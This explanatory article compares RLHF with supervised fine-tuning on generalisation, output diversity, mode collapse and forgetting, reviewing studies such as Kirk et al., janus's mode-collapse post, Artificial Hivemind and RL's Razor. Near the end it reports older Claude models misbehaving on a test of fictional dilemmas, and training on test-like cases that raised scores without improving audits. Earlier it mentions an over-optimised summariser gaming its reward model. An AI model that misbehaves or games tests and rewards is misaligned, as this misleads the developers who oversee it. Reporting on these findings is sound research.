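The researchers compared three versions of LLaMA 7B. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, the second added best-of-16 sampling with a reward model, and the third was trained with PPO against the same reward model. Best-of-16 sampling uses the reward model without reinforcement learning, so including it helps to separate the effects of the two.

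The team trained its own summarisation models on OpenAI's Reddit data and used the Stanford group's released models for instruction following. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and at least one that did not.

| Task | Similar to training | Less similar | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Reddit posts | News articles | – |
| Instructions | New instructions generated in the same way | AlpacaEval, drawn from several public datasets | Instructions with several linked steps |

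One of the multi-step instructions asked the model to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today. GPT-4 compared every output with a reference, either a human summary or an answer from Davinci003.

RLHF and best-of-16 sampling both beat supervised fine-tuning on all five test sets. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF at summarisation but worse at following instructions.

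A model can perform better on every test set and still generalise worse, if generalisation is measured by how much performance drops on unfamiliar prompts. Suppose one model's win rate falls from 50% on familiar prompts to 30% on unfamiliar ones, and another's falls from 40% to 25%. The first model is better on both sets, but its drop is 20 points rather than 15. By this measure, the three methods had similar drops to one another on news articles and on AlpacaEval, and RLHF's drop was clearly smaller only on the multi-step instructions. RLHF and best-of-16 may also have had a slight advantage on AlpacaEval, because their results in direct comparisons with the supervised model were about 3.5 points better there than on the familiar instructions.

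The results on news articles depend on the judge. Two people rated the summaries of 25 inputs from each summarisation test set to check GPT-4's judgments.

| How often the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference | Supervised model | RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, GPT-4 | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit posts, people | 40% | 48% |
| News articles, GPT-4 | 8% | 24% |
| News articles, people | 30% | 30% |

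GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's news summaries three times as often as the supervised model's, while people who read summaries of 25 articles rated the two models equally. That sample is too small to rule out a difference, but the human ratings don't support one as large as GPT-4's preferences suggest. The study didn't check GPT-4's judgements against human ratings for instruction following, where the RLHF model's answers tended to be longer and GPT-4 may have favoured them for their length.

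The best evidence for better generalisation therefore comes from one difficult test set scored by an automatic judge. Kirk and colleagues mentioned Goldberg's honesty argument as a possible reason for the advantage but did not test it.

### Sixteen summaries of the same post

To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and scored every set in three ways:

- Wording: how many different words and short phrases the set contained, adjusted for length.
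- Meaning: how far apart the summaries were when another model represented each as a vector.
- Logic: how often sentences from different summaries contradicted each other rather than implying each other.

They also measured variety across posts, using one summary of each of the 500 posts. A model might write nearly the same summary of a post every time and still write very different summaries of different posts.

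For a single post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less varied in wording and meaning than the supervised model's. Across posts, they were only slightly less varied. The measure of logical variety showed no meaningful difference in either case.

The team repeated the experiment with OPT, an older family of models, in five sizes. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters. Higher scores mean more variety.

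| Measure | Same post, supervised | Same post, RLHF | Across posts, supervised | Across posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The logical measure of variety also fell sharply for a single post in OPT models of every size. Across posts, the smallest OPT model showed a clear loss of variety, but the largest showed none. Kirk and colleagues considered the loss across posts in LLaMA the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. The OPT scores make that finding less certain than the loss for a single prompt, which was large in every model.

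Both experiments concern summaries, where a lack of variety does little harm because most readers want only one summary. Initial tests on instruction following found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because the measures were designed for short texts.

### Three explanations for the loss

The simplest explanation for the loss of variety is that an objective of maximising reward alone does nothing to preserve it. Korbak and colleagues expected the KL penalty to fix this by making the original model's distribution part of the target. With the penalty, the best policy keeps the original odds between any two answers that have the same reward.

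However, reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score. If error alone makes the scores of two equally good answers differ by 0.3, the formula multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 400 when β is 0.05, the value Kirk's team used. The penalty prevents total collapse, but a small difference in score can still remove most of the variety.

The errors may also be biased in one direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute the loss of variety to typicality bias, a tendency of raters to favour familiar text. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), they found that raters tend to choose the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. If so, a reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would have the same bias.

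Suppose three jokes are equally funny, but raters slightly prefer familiar ones. This preference adds 0.2 × log q to each joke's reward, where q is the joke's original probability. A rater would choose the most familiar joke over the least familiar one 55% of the time. With this reward, the formula raises each original probability to the power 1 + 0.2/β and then rescales the results to add up to one.

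| Joke | Original probability | Best policy at β = 0.1 | Best policy at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 78% | 92% |
| B | 30% | 17% | 7% |
| C | 20% | 5% | 1% |

A preference that would be hard to notice in the comparisons has nearly eliminated joke C.

Both explanations predict that a larger β will preserve more variety. Kirk and colleagues tried values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 and found that larger values reduced variety for a single prompt. The summaries generally got worse as well.

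This result suggests that the training process, which stops short of the formula's optimum, contributes to the loss. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already warned that such formulas are only a rough guide to practice.

One possible mechanism, which Kirk's team did not test, involves the two terms that the KL divergence averages, log p(y) and −log q(y). Training can reduce the first by spreading probability over more answers, and the second by favouring answers that the supervised model considers likely. If it reduces the second more easily, a strong penalty will push the policy towards a few very typical answers.

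Best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model as RLHF, yet its summaries of different posts were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's. The reward model alone therefore can't explain why RLHF reduced variety across posts. The researchers did not report best-of-16's variety among summaries of a single post, where RLHF reduced variety much more.

### The example that was not RLHF

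The idea that RLHF destroys variety was popular before anyone had measured it carefully. One source was *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by a researcher writing as janus. It compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which janus believed had been trained with RLHF.

When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer to the question. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. When janus changed a sentence partway through the reply, the model adapted to the change but usually returned to almost the same ending. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42.

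Janus later added a correction after several credible sources explained that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour with dozens of people for months, and nobody had pointed out the mistake. Janus also removed the part of the original title that blamed RLHF.

The observations still show that a model can lose variety through supervised fine-tuning, partly on highly rated model outputs, without any reinforcement learning. This favours an explanation based on the data, since selecting highly rated answers can pass on the raters' tastes, as a reward model does. But fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that models can also be more varied than the text they are meant to match, and that fine-tuning can correct the mismatch in either direction.

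The post does contain a real example of RLHF, from OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries. A policy over-optimised against its reward model wrote every summary to the same template, including the misspelling "postponees".

### Can a higher temperature bring variety back?

If training only sharpened a model's probabilities, raising the sampling temperature would undo the change. Janus tried this with text-davinci-002. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text quickly became nonsense.

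A calculation shows why. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 99% and divides the other 1% equally among a thousand tokens, most of which make no sense in context. At a temperature of 1.9, the favoured token falls to 30% and the thousand others share the remaining 70% equally, so most of the added probability goes to tokens that make no sense.

Meta had more success with Llama 2-Chat, where Touvron and colleagues found that RLHF changed the best sampling temperature, so they had to readjust it as training went on. When they sampled 10 to 100 answers and looked for the one with the highest reward, the best temperature for the RLHF model was between 1.2 and 1.3. The extra randomness helped the model find better answers, which suggests that some of the lost variety could still be recovered.

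The effect also depended on the prompt. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at a range of temperatures. A higher temperature continued to add variety after each round of RLHF when the prompt was creative, such as a request for a poem. But when the prompt was factual, such as a question about a capital city, the model increasingly gave the same answer at any temperature, as it should when only one answer is right. This difference suggests that the reward caused the loss of variety, because a general fault in training would probably have affected both kinds of prompt.

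### When different models give the same answer

By 2025, researchers were also asking whether different companies' models had become alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models, and each model answered each request 50 times. They then measured how similar the answers were on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

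For the 25 models examined in detail, answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these numbers look more alarming than they should. The 2025 paper compared them only with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, and any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32%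 of these pairs were above 0.8.

Some of the effect remained. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. The river also appeared in 90% of the original answers about time that the critics could obtain, and in 81% of answers from 15 newer models. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics the critics tried, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Neither team had a reliable set of human answers, so nobody knows whether the models are less varied than people.

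It is also unclear how much of the similarity comes from RLHF. Jiang and colleagues did not compare models before and after alignment, and left open whether the cause was pretraining text, alignment, or training on other models' outputs. Companies train their models separately, so agreement between different models could come from shared text or shared tastes among raters, but not from the accidents of one training run. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, which studied book reviews and code, identifies alignment as the likely cause. It also found that the narrowing sometimes helps, because models more often write efficient code.

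In another of Jiang's experiments, 25 people rated each of 750 answers, and the researchers compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The scores agreed less with the ratings among answers that people considered about equally good. Reward models may therefore give different scores to equally good answers, which is enough to reduce variety under the formula. However, some drop in agreement is inevitable when a test includes only answers of similar quality, because the remaining differences in the ratings are mostly noise.

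### Getting variety without retraining

Users can recover some variety by changing the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method that Zhang's team proposed. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, instead of one joke, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A model that nearly always tells the same joke when asked for one has to produce others to complete the list.

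The probabilities may not be what makes this method useful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request to list all the answers. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with the original version of Zhang's prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

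Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery made answers from the same model much more varied, by a measure based on their vectors. Among the answers the researchers could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of different ideas did not rise significantly, so part of the added variety may have been in wording.

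These results fit the view that feedback reweights what a model can already do, because a prompt couldn't bring back answers that training had erased. Developers can also protect variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists methods that keep rare but good answers in the preference data or reward novelty alongside usefulness.

### New rules for an old game

Later experiments gave stronger evidence that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, though they used rewards that a program could check rather than human preferences. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used two tasks to train an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. The model had to make 24 by doing arithmetic with the numbers on four cards, and to follow directions through city streets.

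The model was trained under one set of rules and tested under another. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as specified in the prompt. For navigation, the model was trained with compass directions and tested with left and right. Both methods started from the same model, which already had some supervised fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computation.

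| Accuracy under the new rules | Starting model | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation steps, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation steps, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, but only slightly in the card game, where the model still failed most of the time. The damage from further supervised fine-tuning was clearer than these gains, since it nearly eliminated the model's ability to navigate with left and right.

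The advantage also depended on the training setup. During reinforcement learning, the model received a program's feedback on its errors and could try again. With up to ten checks per problem, accuracy on the text version of the card game under new rules rose by 6 points. With only one check, it rose by half a point, so most of the gain depended on the chance to revise, which the RLHF of 2023 did not provide. Reinforcement learning also failed when the researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning, because the program could not score the base model's rambling answers. Nor could it fix a model that had already fitted its demonstrations too closely.

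Choosing better demonstrations may narrow the generalisation gap between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) studies models that handle images and text, and proposes filtering the supervised training data for this purpose.

### Learning without forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how models lose old skills when they learn a new one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or using software tools, and a larger model on a robotics task, then tested the models on unrelated skills. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better than supervised fine-tuning.

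The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. In a small experiment with images of digits, this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method the researchers used. For the language models it explained 71%.

The digit experiment also shows why reinforcement learning moves a model less. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones, and any even label counted as correct for an even digit. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original model gives the five even labels a total probability of 60%, including 5% for "0". The smallest change that makes the model always correct is to remove the odd labels and rescale the rest, which gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.6), or about 0.5. If the demonstrations label every even digit "0", the model must put all its probability on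 "0" to match them, which gives a divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3. Reinforcement learning tends towards the smaller change because it starts from answers the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning fits the demonstrations even when that takes a larger change.

To find out which feature of reinforcement learning mattered, the researchers compared four methods on the science questions.

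| Method | Whose answers it trains on | Pushes down wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own | Yes | Low |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | The model's own | No | Low |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | Someone else's | No | High |
| SimPO, a relative of DPO | Someone else's | Yes | High |

The source of the answers affected forgetting, but negative feedback did not. This supports training on a model's own answers, as did the comparisons of online and offline DPO. It doesn't refute Goldberg's argument that negative feedback can correct a wrong rule, which the experiment did not test.

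Reinforcement learning was not essential for limiting forgetting. In the digit experiment, the researchers calculated which demonstrations would require the smallest change to the model, and supervised fine-tuning on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning worked about as well as the original training. Human writers would struggle to produce ideal demonstrations because these depend on what the model would have said anyway, which the writers don't know. Schulman made the same point about honesty.

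These results may also explain Chu's, because a model that has moved only a short distance is more likely to keep its ability to read and follow a new rule. However, the experiments used small models and checkable answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues could not explain why moving further makes a model forget.

RLHF's loss of variety may not be inevitable. When all correct answers earn the same reward, the smallest change to the model that increases the reward leaves their relative probabilities the same, which preserves the variety among them. Rewards based on human preferences are rarely equal, which suggests that the reward is a major cause of the loss.

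### When good behaviour carries over

A developer also needs a model's values to generalise, which seems to depend as much on the content of the training as on the method. *Teaching Claude Why*, published by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic in May 2026, reported experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being in the situation. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

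The experiments suggest that a model learns more widely applicable behaviour from reasons than from examples of the right choice. They also show how a test that resembles the training data could mislead a developer. They compared kinds of training material, so they don't show whether feedback or demonstrations generalise better.

Good results of this kind are not yet routine. Alignment training still often changes a model's behaviour only in narrow contexts.
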